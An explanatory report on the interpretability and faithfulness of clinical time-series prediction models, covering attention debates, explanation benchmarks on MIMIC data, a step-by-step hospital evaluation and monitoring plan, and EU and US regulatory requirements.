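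Testing accuracy on held-out records could not reveal the danger because those records contained the same pattern. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died under intensive care, 15% would have died without it, and 10% of other patients died. A model that predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma scores better than one that predicts 15%, but only the 15% figure is relevant to deciding whether to send one of them home.

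A readable term helps only if the reader knows enough to question it. Deleting the asthma input may not be enough to correct the problem, because a retrained model could learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions. This model was also not a sequence model, and a doctor can examine its graph of risk against age far more easily than weights that change with every patient.

Interpretable models make such problems easier to find, but investigators can sometimes find them in black boxes too. Rudin described an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient, and wrote that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have kept the problem from going unnoticed. But the network's own developers had noticed it.

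### The 2019 dispute over attention

RETAIN was one of many models whose creators offered attention weights as an explanation of the model's predictions. Jain and Wallace tested this idea on networks that process text in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). If attention shows what matters, it should agree with other measures of importance, and moving it to different words should change the prediction.

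The main networks usually failed both tests. One test compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. On the classification tasks, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative film review, attention fell mainly on the word "waste", but moving that attention to "was" left the prediction unchanged.

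The likely cause was the recurrent network between the words and the attention, which added information from the surrounding words to each word's representation before the model weighed it. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. RETAIN falls between these two designs because it applies its weights to each visit separately but uses recurrent networks to choose them.

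Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained model learns its attention together with its other parts, so replacing the weights for one text at a time is not a fair test. They proposed four checks, which gave the following results when the task was to identify diabetes from hospital discharge summaries:

- **Equal weights.** Forcing the network to weigh every word equally lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention was doing useful work. On news articles it made almost no difference, which makes those articles a poor test of attention.
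- **Random seeds.** Attention for patients without diabetes already varied a good deal between eight networks trained with different seeds, so some of the variation that Jain and Wallace found was normal.
- **A simpler model.** A model that read each word in isolation scored 0.753 with the trained network's attention weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to give the same predictions with very different attention. It kept an F1 of 0.775, but adversarial weights of this kind gave the simpler model a score of only 0.503.

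Both sides were partly right. The simpler model shows that attention had captured real information about which words matter. The adversary shows that a network with different attention can make the same predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone looking for one true explanation. They also found the evidence of weak correlations convincing.

Researchers then modified attention to make it more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova questioned why the field needed attention as an explanation when methods designed to measure importance already existed.

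### Six methods on hospital records

In March 2026, Fan, Wu and colleagues compared attention with some of those methods on hospital data in a benchmark, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They used MIMIC-IV, a version of the MIMIC archive, to train three networks: StageNet, which is recurrent; a Transformer, which relies on attention; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. They trained each one to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

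This gave nine network-task pairs. For about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task, the researchers compared six explanation methods with one another and with random scores. They rated each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which would give 0.285 for explanation A in the earlier example and 0.022 for explanation B. Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so it applied to only six of the pairs.

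| Method | How it scores an entry | Wins against random scores | Wins against the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | Weights attention by how strongly the output responds to it | 6 of 6 | 25 of 30 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the output's response as the record changes from a reference to its real values | 9 of 9 | 34 of 42 |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimates the entry's average effect across many combinations of other entries | 9 of 9 | 22 of 42 |
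| GIM | Corrects gradients for the way attention layers compensate for changes | 7 of 9 | 14 of 42 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares activity inside the network with its activity on a reference record | 6 of 9 | 14 of 42 |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the record | 6 of 9 | 11 of 42 |

Gradient-weighted attention won most of its comparisons with each of the other methods. It beat Integrated Gradients by only four to two, and a lead at least that large would occur at least a third of the time if the two were equally good. DeepLIFT and LIME each lost to random scores in three of nine comparisons. A method no better than random would win six or more of nine about a quarter of the time, so the win counts are little evidence that either method was useful here. DeepLIFT's three losses were all on networks with attention.

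The leading methods were also faster. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality data would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

The successful method in the benchmark combines attention with gradients, so its result does not show that the attention weights Jain and Wallace criticised are reliable explanations on their own. All six explanations tested were post-hoc, so the benchmark did not cover RETAIN or any other design that calculates each input's contribution within the model.

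The ketoacidosis networks also show how little a faithful explanation may be worth:

| Network | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| StageNet | 99.51% | 0.168 | 0.860 |
| StageAttn | 99.63% | 0.057 | 0.845 |
| Transformer | 99.68% | 0.094 | 0.840 |

An F1 this low means that a network missed most cases, raised mostly false alarms, or both. The Transformer's accuracy and F1 together imply that fewer than four in 1,000 test samples involved ketoacidosis. If the networks shared a test set, a model that never predicted ketoacidosis would have been at least 99.65% accurate, better than two of the three. The random sample of 1,000 would contain about three cases at most, so the explanation scores for this task came almost entirely from patients without the condition and do not show how well any method explains a correct warning.

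Fan and colleagues recommend adding attention layers, arguing that they make a model easier to explain without making it less accurate. That was broadly true for predicting mortality and length of stay. For ketoacidosis, adding attention to StageNet cut F1 by two-thirds. But the area under the precision-recall curve hardly changed, so a different alert threshold might recover the loss.

### Concepts inside a clinical network

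A doctor given a list of important entries may still have to work out how they fit together. A sparse autoencoder tries to find larger patterns. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a small number of active features, which people can examine and name. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each of its 1,280 features covers a few variables over limited periods, and some correspond to conditions such as respiratory failure or shock that required drugs to maintain blood pressure. A separate selector picks the features that drive a particular prediction.

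They tested their method on five networks, using three tasks and two versions of MIMIC. They replaced each important reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, which keeps the record more realistic than deleting the reading would. On four networks, their method had the highest average comprehensiveness. On one of these, it scored 0.086, compared with 0.060 for Integrated Gradients and 0.002 for random scores. On the fifth network, it scored 0.016, while the best method scored 0.071. That network mixes information from different variables, which the autoencoder cannot easily separate.

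Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 feature labels written by a language model, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, which is evidence that the labels are plausible. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, the written explanations based on these features were no longer clearly better than those based on individual readings. They also warn that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from almost any source, whether or not the explanation matches the network's calculation.

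*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites criticisms of sparse autoencoders from work on language models, where autoencoders with different random seeds found different features and random versions matched trained ones on some tests. When Yeo's team retrained their whole system, the matched features shared 77% of their variables. This is fairly good agreement, but an auditor would find somewhat different concepts after retraining.

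The most useful result for a hospital comes from applying a mortality network trained on MIMIC-III to later admissions in MIMIC-IV:

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Network's AUC | 0.861 | 0.864 |
| Comprehensiveness: sparse autoencoder | 0.149 | 0.130 |
| Comprehensiveness: attention | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| Comprehensiveness: Integrated Gradients | 0.086 | 0.045 |

The network ranked the new patients as well as before, but the measured faithfulness of Integrated Gradients fell by almost half. A team that monitored only the AUC would not learn that its explanations had become less reliable.

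Explanations can also change after trivial edits. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), researchers made small changes to news articles and reviews, such as swapping letters or deleting words. The word with the greatest effect on the prediction changed in 47% of cases for two older language models and 12.5% for four newer ones. The gap was almost the same when they counted only cases where the prediction stayed the same. The newer models were also at least 50 times larger, so size may be the reason. The researchers measured each word's importance by deleting it and running the model again. An explanation that changed could therefore still be faithful, since the edit may have changed which words the model relied on.

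### A language model built around concepts

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, argue that post-hoc methods are unreliable because ordinary training gives a model no reason to be explainable. They built an alternative, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before choosing a token, it passes its internal state through a layer of concepts, many of which have human-readable names from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each possible token y is then an exact sum:

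score(y) = Σ (contribution of each concept to y) + remainder(y).

If "infection" contributes 1.2 to the score for "antibiotics", removing that concept at this layer lowers the score by exactly 1.2. The remainder is the part of the score that the concepts do not cover. Training also hides random tokens from the model, so texts with missing words resemble its training data, which addresses one of the weaknesses of deletion tests.

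The sum does not show how the rest of the network decided that "infection" was present, and the concept may carry information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but someone who read only the label would misunderstand it. They say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

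Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The models also differed in other ways, so that gap does not show how much interpretability itself affects performance. In more controlled comparisons, the concept layer slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The same company produced both the model and the measures of interpretability, and the tests did not cover predictions from hospital records.

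### What an explanation adds to a score

A faithful explanation can show what a model's accuracy depends on, and so which changes could reduce it. Researchers had to alter the test records to find out whether the kidney-injury networks depended on the hour when a blood sample was taken. A faithful explanation might have shown this directly.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations can serve this purpose only if they make claims that others can test, reproduce and use to predict behaviour. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. An internal feature that responds to male doctors could represent the profession or the sex, and finding out which would require examples of female doctors or of men with other jobs. Similarly, a feature that responds to blood samples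 taken at a late hour might represent the time or a doctor's concern, and the hospital would need records in which one occurs without the other to tell which.

A faithful explanation can expose leakage, but only to someone who recognises it. A highlighted diagnosis code looks reassuring to a doctor who does not know that staff enter the code after discharge. The networks in the March 2026 benchmark used diagnosis codes as inputs, and the paper does not specify whether these came from earlier stays. If they came from the current stay, the best explanation method would faithfully explain a model that used information that would not be available at the time of prediction.

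An explanation also does not prevent problems when a supplier changes an input. After the correction to the lactate analyser, the simple model that adds 5 points of risk per unit of reported lactate gives risks that are too low. A doctor who checks its sum will find no mistake, because the formula is exactly what the model uses, but the meaning of the reading has changed. Developers can learn from the explanation that lactate matters enough to monitor closely, but they still have to monitor it.

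Drift causes the same problem. If a new treatment makes high lactate less dangerous, the model will still add 5 points per unit, and its explanation will accurately show this. The error becomes visible only when someone compares the predictions with patient outcomes.

Explanation software also needs maintenance. A sparse autoencoder is trained on one network, so a hospital that retrains its model may have to train a new autoencoder, have clinicians check the labels again and update any guidance that refers to the old features. If it keeps the old autoencoder, clinicians may continue to receive fluent explanations of the old model.

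## How to evaluate an interpretable sequence model for deployment

A hospital can test for many of these faults before any patient depends on the model. Suppose it has a new version of its early-warning model that scores each patient every six hours and lists the inputs that contributed most to each score. The hospital has 10,000 stays a year, averaging five days, so the model produces about 200,000 scores a year. Patients deteriorate in 100 of the stays. All figures for this hospital, including costs and limits, are illustrative.

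### Decide what an alert is for

The hospital first has to write down who will act on an alert, what they will do and how soon. Here, a nurse from the rapid response team will examine the patient within an hour. The model predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Agreeing on these details takes a few meetings, and it can expose a label that differs from the real goal, as happened with the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. It also lets the hospital choose an alert threshold by net benefit.

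The hospital must also decide what counts as one case. Suppose each of the 100 patients who deteriorated had four scores in the 24 hours beforehand. The model alerts for 60 of them, at two of the four scores on average and never earlier in the stay. It also alerts in 500 of the other stays, six times each on average.

| | Counting every score | Counting each stay once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 120 | 60 |
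| False alerts | 3,000 | 500 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 3.8% | 10.7% |

Both columns describe the same alerts. A supplier could advertise the specificity from the first and the sensitivity from the second, and both figures would be correct.

The difference can be just as large with real records. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) examined a model that scores hospital patients every hour. With a 3% threshold, the model produced 656,134 hourly alerts, and 5.8% of them preceded a deterioration within 12 hours. Counting only each patient's first alert left 85,388, and 11.5% of those patients deteriorated later in their stay.

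Schuler and colleagues recommend counting first alerts, because a patient's condition may change once staff respond to an alert, and the rest of the stored record then no longer represents live use. The number of first alerts fairly estimates the workload if staff ignore later ones. The number of patients who deteriorated after a first alert estimates the maximum number the alerts could help.

That upper limit can be far too high. Schuler and colleagues simulated "patients" as objects drifting along a line, with a treatment that pushed them back but could come too late. At one threshold, 348 patients had a bad outcome after a first alert, but acting on the same alerts in a simulated trial prevented only 74 bad outcomes. The comparison is rough because the paper reports 908 first alerts at a lower threshold, more than the 500 patients listed for the test set.

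If a hospital will send repeat alarms, it should test the model using the same rule for when alarms repeat. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) muted repeat alarms for 30 minutes, then measured the share of events that had an alarm and the share of alarms that were correct. This method suits patients who recover and then deteriorate again.

### Split the records by patient, date and hospital

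The developers train the model on hospital stays from 2021 to 2024, use 2025 to choose settings and thresholds, and test on the first half of 2026. Splitting by date can reveal whether the model depends on old routines. They also keep a second hospital's records out of training, which can reveal whether it depends on local habits. Keeping each patient in only one part of the data stops the model from scoring well by recognising patients it has already seen.

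These rules conflict when a patient returns. Someone admitted in 2022 and again in 2026 belongs in both the training and test periods. Leaving returning patients out of the test avoids the overlap, but it removes many people with long-term illnesses, even though the live model will be used on them again. The developers should report results with and without returning patients.

Guarding against leakage means reconstructing the record as it stood when each score was produced, which is probably the most laborious part of preparing the data. For example, a blood result should enter the test at the time it reached the record, not when the nurse took the sample.

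Strict splits leave fewer events to test on. Half a year of data has about 50 deteriorations, so a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* repeated its experiment on six splits by date, which gives some idea of how much a result depends on the period. There is a strong case for testing at each hospital, because hospitals using Epic's revised sepsis model needed very different thresholds.

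### Report lead time and alerts per day

An alert ten minutes before a transfer to intensive care counts as correct but leaves the nurse almost no time to help. Updating predictions only every six hours shortens the warning further. If a warning sign enters the record eight hours before a patient deteriorates, the next update comes two to eight hours before the deterioration, or five on average.

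*Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (2021) reports the median warning time for correctly flagged patients and the average number of admissions per day with an alert. Both are useful, but a better model can have a shorter median warning time. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate. One model flags 30 of them 12 hours ahead, and another flags the same 30 just as early plus 30 more four hours ahead. The second model's median is only eight hours because it includes the extra patients. The hospital should also report how many of the 100 patients had at least, say, four hours' warning.

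Recall also depends on what counts as a detected event. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) counts a deterioration as detected even if the alert comes up to two hours afterward, so its recall for deterioration can include alerts that came too late to be warnings.

The hospital's model produces 3,120 alerts a year, or 8.5 a day, and 52 for each deteriorating patient it finds. If each check takes 20 minutes, a nurse would spend nearly three hours a day on them. Sending only the first alert in each stay would reduce this to about half an hour, but a patient whose first alert was false would get no later warning. The team can do these calculations with little extra work because it already has the predictions.

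### Retrain the model and compare its explanations

The team then trains the model with five random seeds. For each pair of models, it counts the patients who get an alert from one but not the other. These counts can reveal underspecification that average scores don't show.

The team should also compare the explanations. It can rank the inputs for a patient by the size of their contributions and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

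ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of inputs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of input i. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Input | Rank in model A | Rank in model B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pulse | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breathing rate | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Age | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

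With many inputs, ρ can be very high even when the part that doctors see has changed completely. Suppose a model ranks 200 inputs and the screen shows the top five. If retraining swaps the inputs ranked 1 to 5 with those ranked 6 to 10 and leaves the rest in place, ρ is 0.9998, but doctors see five different inputs.

Two measures that Zhang and colleagues used to study small text edits can detect this. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top input changes. Top-five overlap is the number of inputs that appear in both top-five lists, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists that share four inputs have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. After the edits, the average overlap was about 0.61 for the two older language models and 0.85 to 0.89 for the four newer ones. The hospital can't use these figures as a standard because they reflect changes to the text rather than retraining.

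Some explanation methods involve random sampling, so the team should first run the method twice on the same model. If the two runs agree no better than runs on different models, the disagreement comes from the method's sampling. The comparison should also check whether each input raised or lowered the risk, because ranking inputs by the size of their effect ignores direction.

Models may disagree because they rely on different inputs that carry nearly the same information, so disagreement does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. To check for this, the hospital could group related inputs, such as all blood pressure readings, and repeat the comparison. If the top group still changes for more than a fifth of flagged patients, the hospital should not present that group to doctors as the reason for concern. There is little evidence on how explanations change when clinical models are retrained.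 The best example so far is the retrained sparse autoencoder, whose features agreed fairly well with the originals.

The computing time depends on the explanation method and on how many scores the team explains. Fan and colleagues' estimate for Kernel SHAP works out to about eight seconds per explanation. At that rate, explaining the 560 flagged stays once for each of five models would take about six hours, and explaining every score from a year would take about three months. The team should start with the flagged stays and a random sample of the others.

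### Change when and how often staff take measurements

A sequence model may depend on the hospital's timetable as well as on the patient's condition. To test this, the team edits copies of the test records and runs the finished model again, with no retraining. These edits are a good start:

- Move every time of day by three hours but keep the intervals the same. The predictions should hardly change.
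- Delay laboratory results by 30 minutes. A result that used to arrive just before an update will now wait almost six hours for the next one.
- Remove every second blood pressure reading. Some loss of accuracy is reasonable because the model has less information.
- Repeat the latest reading without changing its value. A large rise in risk suggests that the model treats frequent measurement as a sign of illness.

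For each edit, the team should count the alerts that appear and disappear separately, because the two can cancel out in the total. A doctor should judge the results of the last test, since staff often measure sicker patients more frequently. A model that uses this information may work well until the hospital changes its monitoring policy.

D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests on kidney-injury networks are the closest evidence for this step, though those tests did not measure harm to patients. Writing the edits might take a week, and the team can reuse them for every later version.

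### Decide which inputs are worth maintaining

Leaving out one input at a time, as Sculley and colleagues advise, would take 200 training runs for a model with 40 inputs and five random seeds per test. If the inputs come from eight sources, such as the laboratory and the pharmacy, leaving out one source at a time would take only 40 runs. Testing by source also makes sense because much of the upkeep comes from the connection to each source.

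Suppose the full model finds 60 deteriorating patients a year and a model without the pharmacy data finds 58 with the same number of alerts, each averaged over five runs with different seeds. If the number found has a standard deviation of 2 between seeds, a difference this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Keeping the pharmacy connection working takes 12 days a year, so the hospital should probably drop it. Without laboratory data, the model finds only 45 patients, so the laboratory connection is worth the 20 days a year it takes to maintain.

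Deleting an input from the finished model shows what will happen if the connection fails overnight, while retraining without the input shows whether the hospital needs it at all. A model may fail badly when an input is deleted but work well after retraining, because retraining lets it use other inputs instead. The case for testing inputs this way rests mainly on reasoning about how dependencies work, since nobody has measured how much maintenance it saves.

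The team should also compare the whole model with something simpler, such as logistic regression on each patient's latest readings and their changes over the past day. *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* compared its models with an existing rule that raised an alert for any abnormal laboratory result on a list. The rule found 37% of cases on average across three hospitals. For a fair comparison, the study set the threshold of one version of each model to match the rule's specificity. Matching the number of alerts per day would be more useful to a hospital with a fixed number of nurses.

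If logistic regression finds 55 patients with the same number of alerts, the sequence model finds five more patients per year, which is not the same as saving five lives. The hospital has to weigh that gain against the extra upkeep. Earlier evidence is mixed. RETAIN clearly outperformed a simple model based on code counts, but the complex models of civil war lost their advantage when researchers removed leakage. Comparing the sequence model with an ordinary neural network that uses the same inputs would show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by making the model interpretable.

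### Run the model silently

A silent trial, with the predictions hidden from clinicians, can reveal broken connections, late data and differences between current patients and those in the archive. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a blockage that makes infants' kidneys swell. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when researchers tested it silently. They found changes in the infants' ages, the side of the blockage and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent data sets.

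*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for connecting models to hospital records, notes that a silent run can also expose a badly chosen test population. For example, if researchers excluded patients who went home within a day, the live model could not exclude them too, because nobody knows at admission how long a patient will stay.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends keeping the model fixed during this phase and checking calibration, missing data, delays, subgroups and how often patients fall outside the population the model was designed for. A further check is to reconstruct a sample of the live inputs from the archive a month later. Any difference means the archive contains late entries or corrections that the live model never received, or the two systems calculate an input differently.

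*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no formal guidance on silent trials and that researchers run them in very different ways. A three-month trial should be enough to find most data faults, but the hospital would see only about 25 deteriorations, so a sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points. A six-month trial would reduce the margin to 14 points.

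*AI as an intervention* treats a silent trial as a safer step before an expensive randomised trial. If the hospital can't afford a full trial, it could switch on the alerts ward by ward in random order and compare outcomes among all patients. With 100 deteriorations a year, however, it would detect only a very large effect.

### Monitor the model and agree when to withdraw it

Once alerts are live, the team should monitor inputs, errors and explanations for the whole hospital and for subgroups such as wards, age groups and ethnic groups. Every day, the team can check each data source's average values, missing entries and delays. It can also track how often each input is the main reason for an alert. If the share of alerts triggered mainly by lactate falls from 30% to 10% in a week, somebody should call the laboratory.

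Errors take much longer to measure, especially in subgroups. Four equal groups would each have about 25 deteriorations a year, so the team has to combine a year or more of data. Frequent checking also produces false alarms. If the team makes 20 independent checks a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm a month even if nothing is wrong. It therefore needs stricter limits for subgroups or a second check to confirm each alarm.

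Explanations should be checked separately because they can become less faithful to the model while its AUC stays the same, as happened with Integrated Gradients on newer hospital records. Repeating a deletion test such as comprehensiveness every three months would detect such a decline.

The hospital should agree on its response before the model goes live and name a person with the authority to carry it out. Its rule might be:

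- Switch off the alerts if a data source fails for two updates in a row or the model reaches an action limit. Use the old alert rule until an engineer finds the cause.
- Hide the explanations but keep the alerts if comprehensiveness falls to half its value in the silent trial.
- Review patients' notes if the model finds fewer than 45% of deteriorating patients over six months. By chance alone, a model that still finds 60% would fall this low less than 2% of the time.
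- Retire the model if the review finds no likely benefit, if a simpler model does as well for a year, or if nobody has time to maintain it.

Low measured sensitivity should lead to a review instead of an automatic shutdown, because helpful alerts can lower it. If a model flags 60 of 100 impending deteriorations and the alerts prevent half of those 60, then 70 deteriorations still occur, and only 30 of them had an alert. Measured sensitivity falls from 60% to 43%.

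*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that many papers recommend clear ownership and plans for retiring a model, but few studies show how hospitals do this. The mechanisms and incidents described earlier give good support for monitoring inputs, but the particular limits in this rule are matters of judgement.

### Is the plan too expensive?

An obvious objection is that few hospitals could afford all this. The staff time might look like this:

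| Step | Days, first version | Days, each retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and unit of scoring | 5 | 0 |
| Splits and reconstruction of records | 15 | 2 |
| Lead time and alert counts | 2 | 1 |
| Five seeds and their explanations | 8 | 3 |
| Changed measurement times | 5 | 1 |
| Leaving out inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Simpler model | 4 | 1 |
| Silent trial | 30 | 5 |
| Setting up or adjusting monitoring | 20 | 2 |
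| Total | 95 | 15 |

If monitoring then takes a day a week and the hospital retrains the model every three months, upkeep takes about 110 days a year, more than testing the first version. Retraining once a year would save 45 of those days, but the model would have longer to go out of date.

The objection is reasonable for small hospitals, but they could save work by comparing the simpler model early. This takes four days and may show that the sequence model is not worth testing further. Logistic regression also simplifies some steps. With the same data and settings, standard fitting methods give essentially the same weights whatever the seed, and calculating each input's contribution requires no separate explanation software. Hospitals could share the cost of stress tests, but each would still need its own silent trial.

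If a hospital skips the tests, its staff and patients are left to find the faults. But no study shows how many days of later repair the full test plan would save, so a hospital can't calculate whether the plan would save more work than it requires.

### Do explanations create unwarranted trust?

Another objection is that explanations may lead people to follow a model's advice without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias.

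*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. A reasonably good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them.

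The explanations therefore gave little protection, even though some highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis. The gain of about two points could be due to chance. But the study does not support the objection that explanations made matters worse, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, supports the objection more strongly. Laypeople predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's inputs and weights were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes than those who saw a black box, possibly because they had too much information to take in. The explanation was completely faithful, so faithfulness alone does not prevent this problem. Doctors know far more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, so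 the effect on a ward could be smaller.

The hospital should test its own display before using it. It could give 30 clinicians ten cases each, five with a wrong prediction, show the explanations to half of the clinicians, and compare how often each group follows the wrong predictions. Each group would make 75 such decisions, so the test could detect only a difference of roughly 16 percentage points or more. If explanations make clinicians follow more wrong predictions, the hospital can hide the explanations on the wards and still let developers use them to look for faults.

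### What the EU rules require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Suppliers of systems that keep learning after release must also address feedback loops.

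Article 15 does not specify whether to count scores or patients, so the hospital's specificity could be reported as 98.5% or 94.9%. It also does not require anyone to compare explanations after retraining. The Act's documentation rules partly address these issues. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires suppliers to assess what technical measures users need to interpret the output, and to describe any changes planned in advance.

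Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most AI medical devices are high-risk under the EU AI Act because an outside body must assess them under EU device law. After the 2026 amendments, the Act's high-risk requirements apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage.

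The details may still change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which duties it will limit for products whose own laws already provide equal protection. A separate reform could make device law the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on simplifying the device rules in December 2026. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reported that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Until the others follow, suppliers have no official standard for an appropriate level of accuracy.

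### US guidance and the reporting standard

The US Food and Drug Administration's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans covers retraining. A manufacturer can describe future changes in a plan when it applies for authorisation, then make them without a new application if it follows the plan. In the plan, the manufacturer has to list the changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their risks and benefits. For the early-warning model, the plan might allow retraining on new records but not adding a new data source. The plan requires more than a single accuracy figure because the manufacturer must decide in advance what would make an update unacceptable.

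The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers the whole life of a product. It recommends testing performance in relevant subgroups, explaining the model's limits to users and planning how to detect changes in performance after release. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it.

US law also excludes some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a reason to add explanations, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could make software seem to meet the condition when it doesn't.

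TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe their data, how they handled missing values and how they chose any threshold. It also covers calibration, clinical usefulness, performance in key subgroups, fairness, access to data and code, and how users should deal with poor or missing inputs.

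The checklist specifies what researchers should report but sets no minimum standard for the model, so a paper could satisfy every item and still describe a model that no hospital should use. It also omits several of the tests in this plan, such as comparing explanations across seeds or estimating the upkeep of each input. A hospital that wants those results from a supplier will have to ask for them in its contract.
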